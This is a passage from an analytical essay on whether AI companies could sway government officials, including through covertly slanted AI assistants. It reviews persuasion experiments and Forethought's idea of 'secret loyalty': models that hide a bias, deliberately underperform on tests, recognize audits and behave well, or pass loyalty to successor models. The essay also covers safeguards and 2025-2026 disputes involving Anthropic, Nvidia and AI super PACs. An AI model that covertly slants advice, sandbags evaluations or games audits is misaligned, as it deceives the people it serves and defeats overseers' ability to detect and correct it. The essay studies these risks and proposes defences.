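Putting the sponsored books first had little effect, but people chose one more than twice as often when the AI was told to promote them. All five models were about equally effective, so current models in general seem able to do this. When told to hide what it was doing, the AI lost more than half of its advantage over the neutral AI but still led by about 14 percentage points.

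People were hardly better than guesswork at noticing the subtle AI's bias. Only 14.6% of those who talked to it reported any bias, compared with roughly 10% of those who talked to the AI that described all the books neutrally, judging by the published scores. Those who did suspect the subtle AI were usually right about which books it was promoting.

The AI seems to have persuaded people mainly by making the alternatives look worse. It gave the other books short, flat descriptions or added warnings about them, and people were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where it did this more. It rarely made up facts. The researchers didn't assign these techniques at random, so they can't be sure which ones caused the effect. An AI could use the same techniques in a policy memo without stating anything false. An official who asks for options on a dangerous AI company might get a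 page on the merits of inspections but only two dull sentences on seizure, followed by a list of legal risks.

The warning and the "Sponsored" labels reduced the AI's lead over the neutral AI by only about a sixth, which could be due to chance. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments on political persuasion, warnings removed about half of the effect. The difference may be that people don't mind a promoted book if it sounds good, but defend political opinions they already hold. An official's reaction would probably depend on how much she already cared about the question.

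This is the main reason for caution in applying the result to a takeover. Few people have strong feelings about which of several unfamiliar novels to read, and a bad choice does them little harm. The experiment is a better guide to the small decisions that precede a large one, such as which historical precedents to put in a memo, which outside expert to call and which option to list first. Officials often have no preference about these, and a company that influenced enough of them might not have to change anyone's mind about nationalization itself. The experiment also covered only one session, and Salvi and colleagues point out that repeated use could either build trust or make people more suspicious.

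Slanted assistants can also change opinions. In an early study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side, built on GPT-3, a model that is now very old. The assistant affected both what these people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards, and most of them didn't notice its bias.

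*Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, comes closer to what officials do. In one task, Americans played a mayor dividing a city's budget and could consult a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot had a hidden liberal or conservative bias. These people moved towards the chatbot's side even when they belonged to the other party. Those who knew more about AI seemed somewhat less affected, but the relationship was weak.

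### Secret loyalty

In these experiments, the researchers controlled the AI with written instructions, which anyone with access to the system could read. A company could make a slant harder to discover by training it into the model. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) uses the term "secret loyalty" for AI that appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks such an AI would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI company, though a government official, an employee or a foreign power might also arrange one. The AI could give bad advice to the opponents of whoever it serves, and deliberately do poorly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

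In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. The training took a lot of technical work, and the deception models could learn at the time was basic and easy to discover. But Forethought expects secret loyalties to become easier to create as AI does more of the AI research, because fewer people would see how each model was made. A secretly loyal model could then help make the next one loyal too. Outside auditors might miss the loyalty if they had weaker AI than the company or could not inspect the training data.

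Forethought is mainly worried about military AI that could carry out a coup, which would have to pass demanding tests and then act against its users at a chosen moment. A company trying to avoid nationalization might need only a model that is slightly too pessimistic about state ownership. Such a model would be easier to build, and evidence of its bias would be harder to interpret, because an honest model might also be pessimistic about state ownership.

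### What might hold a company back

The more officials the company tries to influence, the more likely one of them is to notice. In the book experiment, about one person in ten both suspected the subtle AI and correctly identified what it was promoting. If each of 30 officials independently had the same chance of spotting a slant, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%. That official might dismiss the slant as an ordinary error, but could also ask another company's model the same question and compare the answers. A company that slanted only the answers reaching the president would run much less risk of detection.

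The company's own employees could also expose the plan. If ten of them knew about it and each had a 5% chance of telling someone in a given year, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. A company could involve fewer people if AI did more of the work, which is one reason Forethought expects secret loyalties to become easier to create.

Many officials who had opposed a takeover on principle would change their minds if they learned that the company had secretly slanted the advice its AI gave the government. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the state will seize it. Slanting the model would reduce this to 10% if nobody found out, but raise it to 80% if somebody did. If p is the chance of exposure, the overall risk is 10% + 70% × p, so slanting the model lowers the risk only if p is less than about 14%.

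The threat of punishment would deter a company less if it already expected to be nationalized. If it put the chance of seizure at 90%, and thought a slanted model would cut this to 60% if nobody found out, slanting the model would lower its overall risk as long as the chance of exposure was below 75%, even if exposure made seizure certain. The threat would therefore deter a company least when officials were closest to taking it over, which is also when they would most need honest advice. But the company would have to have slanted the model beforehand, and a last-minute change might be easier to spot.

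### Safeguards

Officials already have some protection. The Pentagon has three suppliers on GenAI.mil, which it says prevents dependence on any one of them. An official who suspects ChatGPT of favouring OpenAI can ask Gemini or Grok. But the extra suppliers only help if people compare their answers, and someone who uses AI to save time probably won't. Competing developers' models could also share a slant against seizure. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, but that would not fully solve this problem. A model trained by the government or a university would be a better check.

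Independent testing for slant in favour of a model's maker is still mostly a proposal. Forethought wants developers to audit their models for secret loyalties, and *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* calls for outside researchers to test whether models tell the truth and to publicize it when they don't. A simple test could give a model the same facts about a dangerous incident many times, changing only the name of the company responsible. If the model recommended seizing its maker's rivals but only inspecting its maker, that would be hard to defend. This test would miss a slant against nationalization in general, and a secretly loyal model might recognize the test and behave well.

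An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, but it was not aimed at models that favour their makers. Enforcement also seems weak. Wilkinson reports that in February 2026 a coalition of more than 30 groups told the White House budget office that Grok was incompatible with the administration's requirements, yet the federal government has continued to expand its use of Grok.

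Records of officials' AI use would help investigators discover a slant later, and might discourage a company from trying. The National Archives says agencies should keep AI prompts and answers that they rely on for a decision or in official business. But each agency decides when this applies, so an official who treats a conversation as a personal convenience may keep nothing. In October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump that the Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers his and his staff's conversations with chatbots, and asked for a private briefing on how the White House preserves them. Even complete records would be hard to use, because one slanted answer looks much like an honest opinion. Investigators would have to compare many answers to find a pattern.

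American lobbying disclosure law probably doesn't cover AI assistants. It makes lobbyists register and report their clients, but it regulates people, and it exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information. If a senator's aide read in a model's answer that nationalization would be a disaster, the company that made the model would apparently have nothing to report. Congress could extend the law to cover instructions or training that make a model's answers favour its maker's policy interests, which would at least make it an offence to hide them.

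The European Union has gone further by banning AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban, which is part of the AI Act, has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban could apply to a company that secretly slanted its model's advice to a European minister. But a prosecutor would have to show that the model impaired the minister's ability to make an informed decision, and that leaving the company in private hands was likely to do significant harm, which may be what the minister was trying to decide. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it might not protect the officials most likely to propose a takeover.

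## How well have AI companies influenced governments so far?

AI companies have sometimes changed American policy quickly by winning over one powerful official, but they have struggled to keep what they gained. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show the influence that companies now have through executives, lobbyists, lawyers and campaign money. The court filings and news reports describe people making the arguments, and nobody seems to have shown that a company used persuasive AI on officials in any of these cases. Employees may have used their own company's model to draft letters or prepare for meetings, but they would rarely have had to disclose it.

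The companies in these cases wanted a contract, a product on the market, permission to export, or laws they liked. None was fighting nationalization. But a company resisting a takeover would face many of the same officials, so the cases give some idea of what those officials listen to.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to keep using its model Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic kept both conditions but lost the Pentagon as a customer.

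The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in detail. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop two.

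Amodei argued his case mainly by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They exchanged arguments and draft contract language for three months. Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He expressed "tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He also argued his case publicly, in a long essay in January and a New York Times interview in February.

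When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

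On 26 February, Amodei replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other treated it as essential to national security. He refused to give way. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Anthropic complained in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had yet told it directly where the negotiations stood. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

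Michael may have been closer to agreement than his superiors were. On 2 March he wrote a memo describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, but two days later he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Hegseth's letter confirming the designation reached Anthropic the same day. Michael may have been bargaining rather than persuaded, since the designation had put Anthropic under more pressure to settle. Either way, Trump and Hegseth had already announced their decision, and Hegseth had called it final. Anthropic had negotiated with Michael for three months, but he could not protect it from his superiors.

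### Two courts, two answers

The formal designation was narrower than what Hegseth had announced. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, not military contractors' other uses of Claude. Anthropic sued anyway, in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. She did not believe that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to provide its services only days before he called the company a danger, and other officials were still discussing how to work with it on Mythos, its new model.

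A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, but held that the law before it did not require Anthropic to have a bad motive. It was enough that officials reasonably feared the company might design Claude to refuse military tasks. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

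*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, observes that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved. Anthropic defeated one designation completely, but the Pentagon could still bar contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. A company facing nationalization would have the same problem if the state had several ways to take it over.

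The case is still pending. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But a victory may come too late to save Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) reported in September that the Pentagon had almost finished replacing Claude in its classified work.

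Anthropic had unusually broad support in court. The docket in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) lists briefs from 149 former judges, retired military leaders, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Catholic theologians also wrote in support, and that some of them joined former CIA director Leon Panetta in asking for the rehearing. Two of the three judges still sided with the Pentagon.

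The U.S. war with Iran probably hurt Anthropic in court. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict. That is discouraging for a company hoping that courts would block a seizure in a crisis. Truman lost the steel case during a war, but he was taking over whole companies, while Hegseth was choosing what the Pentagon and its contractors could use.

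The two courts also disagreed about how much evidence officials need before they act on a fear of slanted AI. Michael's memo warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic had such access. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

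In the appeals court's view, officials can exclude a supplier because it could tamper with its model, without showing that it has. A company would have to overcome this suspicion whether it wanted to influence officials through the AI they use every day or had never considered doing so.

### Why Anthropic's arguments failed

Supporters of the Pentagon see the dispute as one of principle. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Judge Lin concluded instead that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. Michael's memo partly supports her conclusion, because it cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for calling Anthropic a growing risk. It may also have mattered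 that the Pentagon could do without Anthropic, since other suppliers were willing to accept its terms.

These explanations are compatible, and none of them implies that Anthropic argued badly. Amodei argued largely about what Claude could safely do. Hegseth accepted that the concerns were understandable but objected to a company having the final say, and more evidence about Claude's reliability would not have answered that objection. The objection applies even more directly to nationalization. An official who thinks that only an elected government should control powerful AI may agree that a company is careful and still want to take it over.

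Anthropic might have done better by staying quiet, if Lin is right about why officials acted. A good adviser, human or AI, could have warned Amodei that his essay about drawing hard lines against the abuse of AI would annoy the people he was negotiating with. But he may have known that and published it anyway, because Anthropic was also speaking to its employees, its customers and the public.

The government began working with Anthropic again when the company had something the government wanted. Trump had promised that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. Seven weeks later, Anthropic had not given up either of its two conditions, but Amodei and senior White House officials were discussing how they might collaborate on Mythos, which the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency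 and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos.

This may count as persuasion, since Anthropic had briefed officials on what Mythos could do. But demonstrating a model persuades officials only if its abilities are impressive. It could also work against a company that wants to stay private, because the more useful officials think a model is, the more they may want to control it.

### The restriction on Fable 5

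According to the Cairo Review, officials seem to have improvised the temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, reportedly after a warning from Amazon Web Services. Anthropic presumably wanted to keep the model available.

If that account is right, Amazon influenced officials the most, despite having an apparent reason to keep quiet. It is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so it stood to lose money if officials restricted Fable 5. As the theory of cheap talk predicts, a warning is easier to believe when it goes against the speaker's interests. But Amazon also had an interest in giving the warning, because it would have looked much worse if someone had misused the model through its service and officials had then learned that it knew of the flaw.

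The end of the restriction is weak evidence that Anthropic persuaded anyone. Officials might have lifted it because the company argued well, fixed the flaw or accepted conditions, or because they decided the flaw mattered less than they first thought. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the decision was improvised. The Pentagon dispute, by contrast, produced a 59-page court order that quotes the emails.

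The case also shows how little time a company may have. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued for months before Hegseth set a deadline, and a bill would take longer, but officials who hear of a dangerous flaw may act before the company has made its case. The company then has to persuade them to reverse a decision, which is probably harder than persuading them not to make it, because an official who lifts a restriction will get the blame if something goes wrong.

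### Nvidia's exports to China

Nvidia designs the chips that most frontier AI companies use. To sell its powerful H200 chip in China, it needed the Trump administration's permission but not a vote in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months and built a close relationship with Trump. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

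Nvidia seems to have gained much less from the permission than the approvals suggest. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to Chinese buyers. They included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two technology companies that are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But none of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

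By November 2026 members of both parties in Congress were trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding restrictions. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its own rules to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

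The department's handling of one Nvidia customer drew particular criticism. Its agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, for suspected chip smuggling. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarize, Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November the department put Megaspeed on its export blacklist. If the lawyers influenced the investigation, any benefit to Nvidia lasted about a year.

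Trump might have allowed the H200 sales without Huang's lobbying, because he often favours deals that bring in money for American companies. Even if Huang did change Trump's mind, it is hard to tell how much was due to his arguments and how much to their friendship. Anthropic provides a partial comparison, because it had argued for strong export controls on chips, as Amodei mentioned in his February statement. Trump therefore had access to arguments on both sides from the heads of two large technology companies, and he agreed with the one he was close to. But we would expect the same result if he had preferred exports from the start.

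The reaction in Congress had several causes too. Some legislators had long opposed the sales, the Megaspeed allegations gave them a concrete example, and a controversy over Nvidia's leadership added momentum in November. Congress therefore did not simply consider Huang's arguments and reject them. Nvidia has responded by looking for Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers, and by announcing new measures such as requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

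### Money in the midterm elections

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would sit in Congress, largely through super PACs. These groups can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The two main super PAC networks wanted opposite rules.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter regulation |
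| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei, Anthropic |
| Amount spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Andreessen and Horowitz are venture capitalists, and Brockman is OpenAI's president. The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit, which counted just after the election, when two of the races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, perhaps because it covers only House and Senate races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own donations went to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

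Leading the Future's win rate was 85% and Public First's was 59%, but Leading the Future spread its money more widely and gave to many candidates who were going to win anyway. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how misleading such win rates can be. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, boasted of winning about 92% of its races. White calculated that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost. A network could raise its win rate to almost any level by backing more candidates in safe seats.

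Backing a safe candidate can still be useful. Donors get more meetings with senior congressional staff, and a winner may be grateful but may still disagree with them on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was one of its biggest beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" on AI.

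The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He finished second, despite having almost twice as much AI money on his side.

Leading the Future could claim to have beaten one of the best-known advocates of AI regulation, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The group's real aim may have been to frighten other politicians away from writing laws to regulate AI. If so, the plan partly backfired, because the race mobilized supporters of AI safety and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

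The largest AI spending on a competitive general-election race also failed. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in heavily Republican South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

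Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, replied that regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so its supporters will need a broad coalition. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thinks members of Congress will fear voters more than they fear pro-AI spending.

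Carson and Jacquez have the better account of the election, and Hunt is right about what comes next. The Senate's rules will protect AI companies from most new laws whether or not Leading the Future spends more. The group's money would matter most if it could frighten a few wavering senators, but the losses in South Carolina and elsewhere have probably made senators less afraid of it.

These results are also only indirect evidence about persuasion. An advertisement can persuade a voter, but a legislator who changes her vote because a super PAC might spend $8 million against her is responding to a threat. When the network with links to Anthropic wins, AI companies get more regulation. Public First helped elect the architects of two major state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California. Anthropic may be happy with the rules they write, but a company that helps build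 a majority for regulating AI can't be sure the majority will stop at the rules the company wanted.

### What access secured and what it didn't

AI companies had both their fastest success and their fastest defeat when a few people held the power to decide. Huang needed Trump's agreement and got it without a vote in Congress. Anthropic lost the whole federal government as a customer three days after meeting Hegseth, because Trump could order every agency to stop using Claude. Anthropic also recovered some ground through the same few people, when White House officials wanted Mythos.

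A company's influence over a president lasts only while he is in office and other institutions do not overturn his decisions. The chip sales did not need a vote in Congress, but Congress can still forbid them. Democrats have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration when they take over in January. A promise not to nationalize a company would be similarly easy to undo if it depended on one president's goodwill.

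Public hostility makes an official less willing to be seen siding with an AI company, however good its arguments are. A senator who privately accepts the case against a takeover may still vote for one if most of her voters distrust the industry. But people can want stricter rules without wanting state ownership. Those who reject data centres because they dislike AI, for example, might not want the government to run one. A company could therefore argue to legislators that their voters want AI restrained, and that a government owner might expand the company faster.

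Better persuasion probably wouldn't have changed most of these outcomes. Hegseth had his own reasons for refusing a company a veto, and Huang got his permission without superhuman help. In the elections, both networks had plenty of money to make their case. The most likely exception is the Pentagon contract. Michael and Amodei were trading drafts until the end, and Michael wrote that he was running out of time. An AI that found wording both sides could accept a few weeks earlier might have prevented the whole dispute, but more by negotiating well than by changing anyone's mind about surveillance or weapons.

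The industry did not act together in any of this. OpenAI took a Pentagon contract on the day Anthropic lost its own, and Anthropic supported the export controls that Nvidia was fighting. If the government tried to nationalize only one company, its rivals might bid for its customers. They would be more likely to ally with it if the government proposed to take over all the frontier AI companies at once. Trade groups backed Anthropic in court, which suggests that other firms will oppose a precedent they fear, even when the company in trouble is a competitor.

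These four cases may also make companies look less influential than they are, because all four became public conflicts. When a company persuades an official to drop an idea before she writes it down, no lawsuit or vote follows. The Megaspeed investigation came to light only because reporters looked into it months later. A persuasive AI would be most useful to a company in such private conversations, which outsiders know least about.
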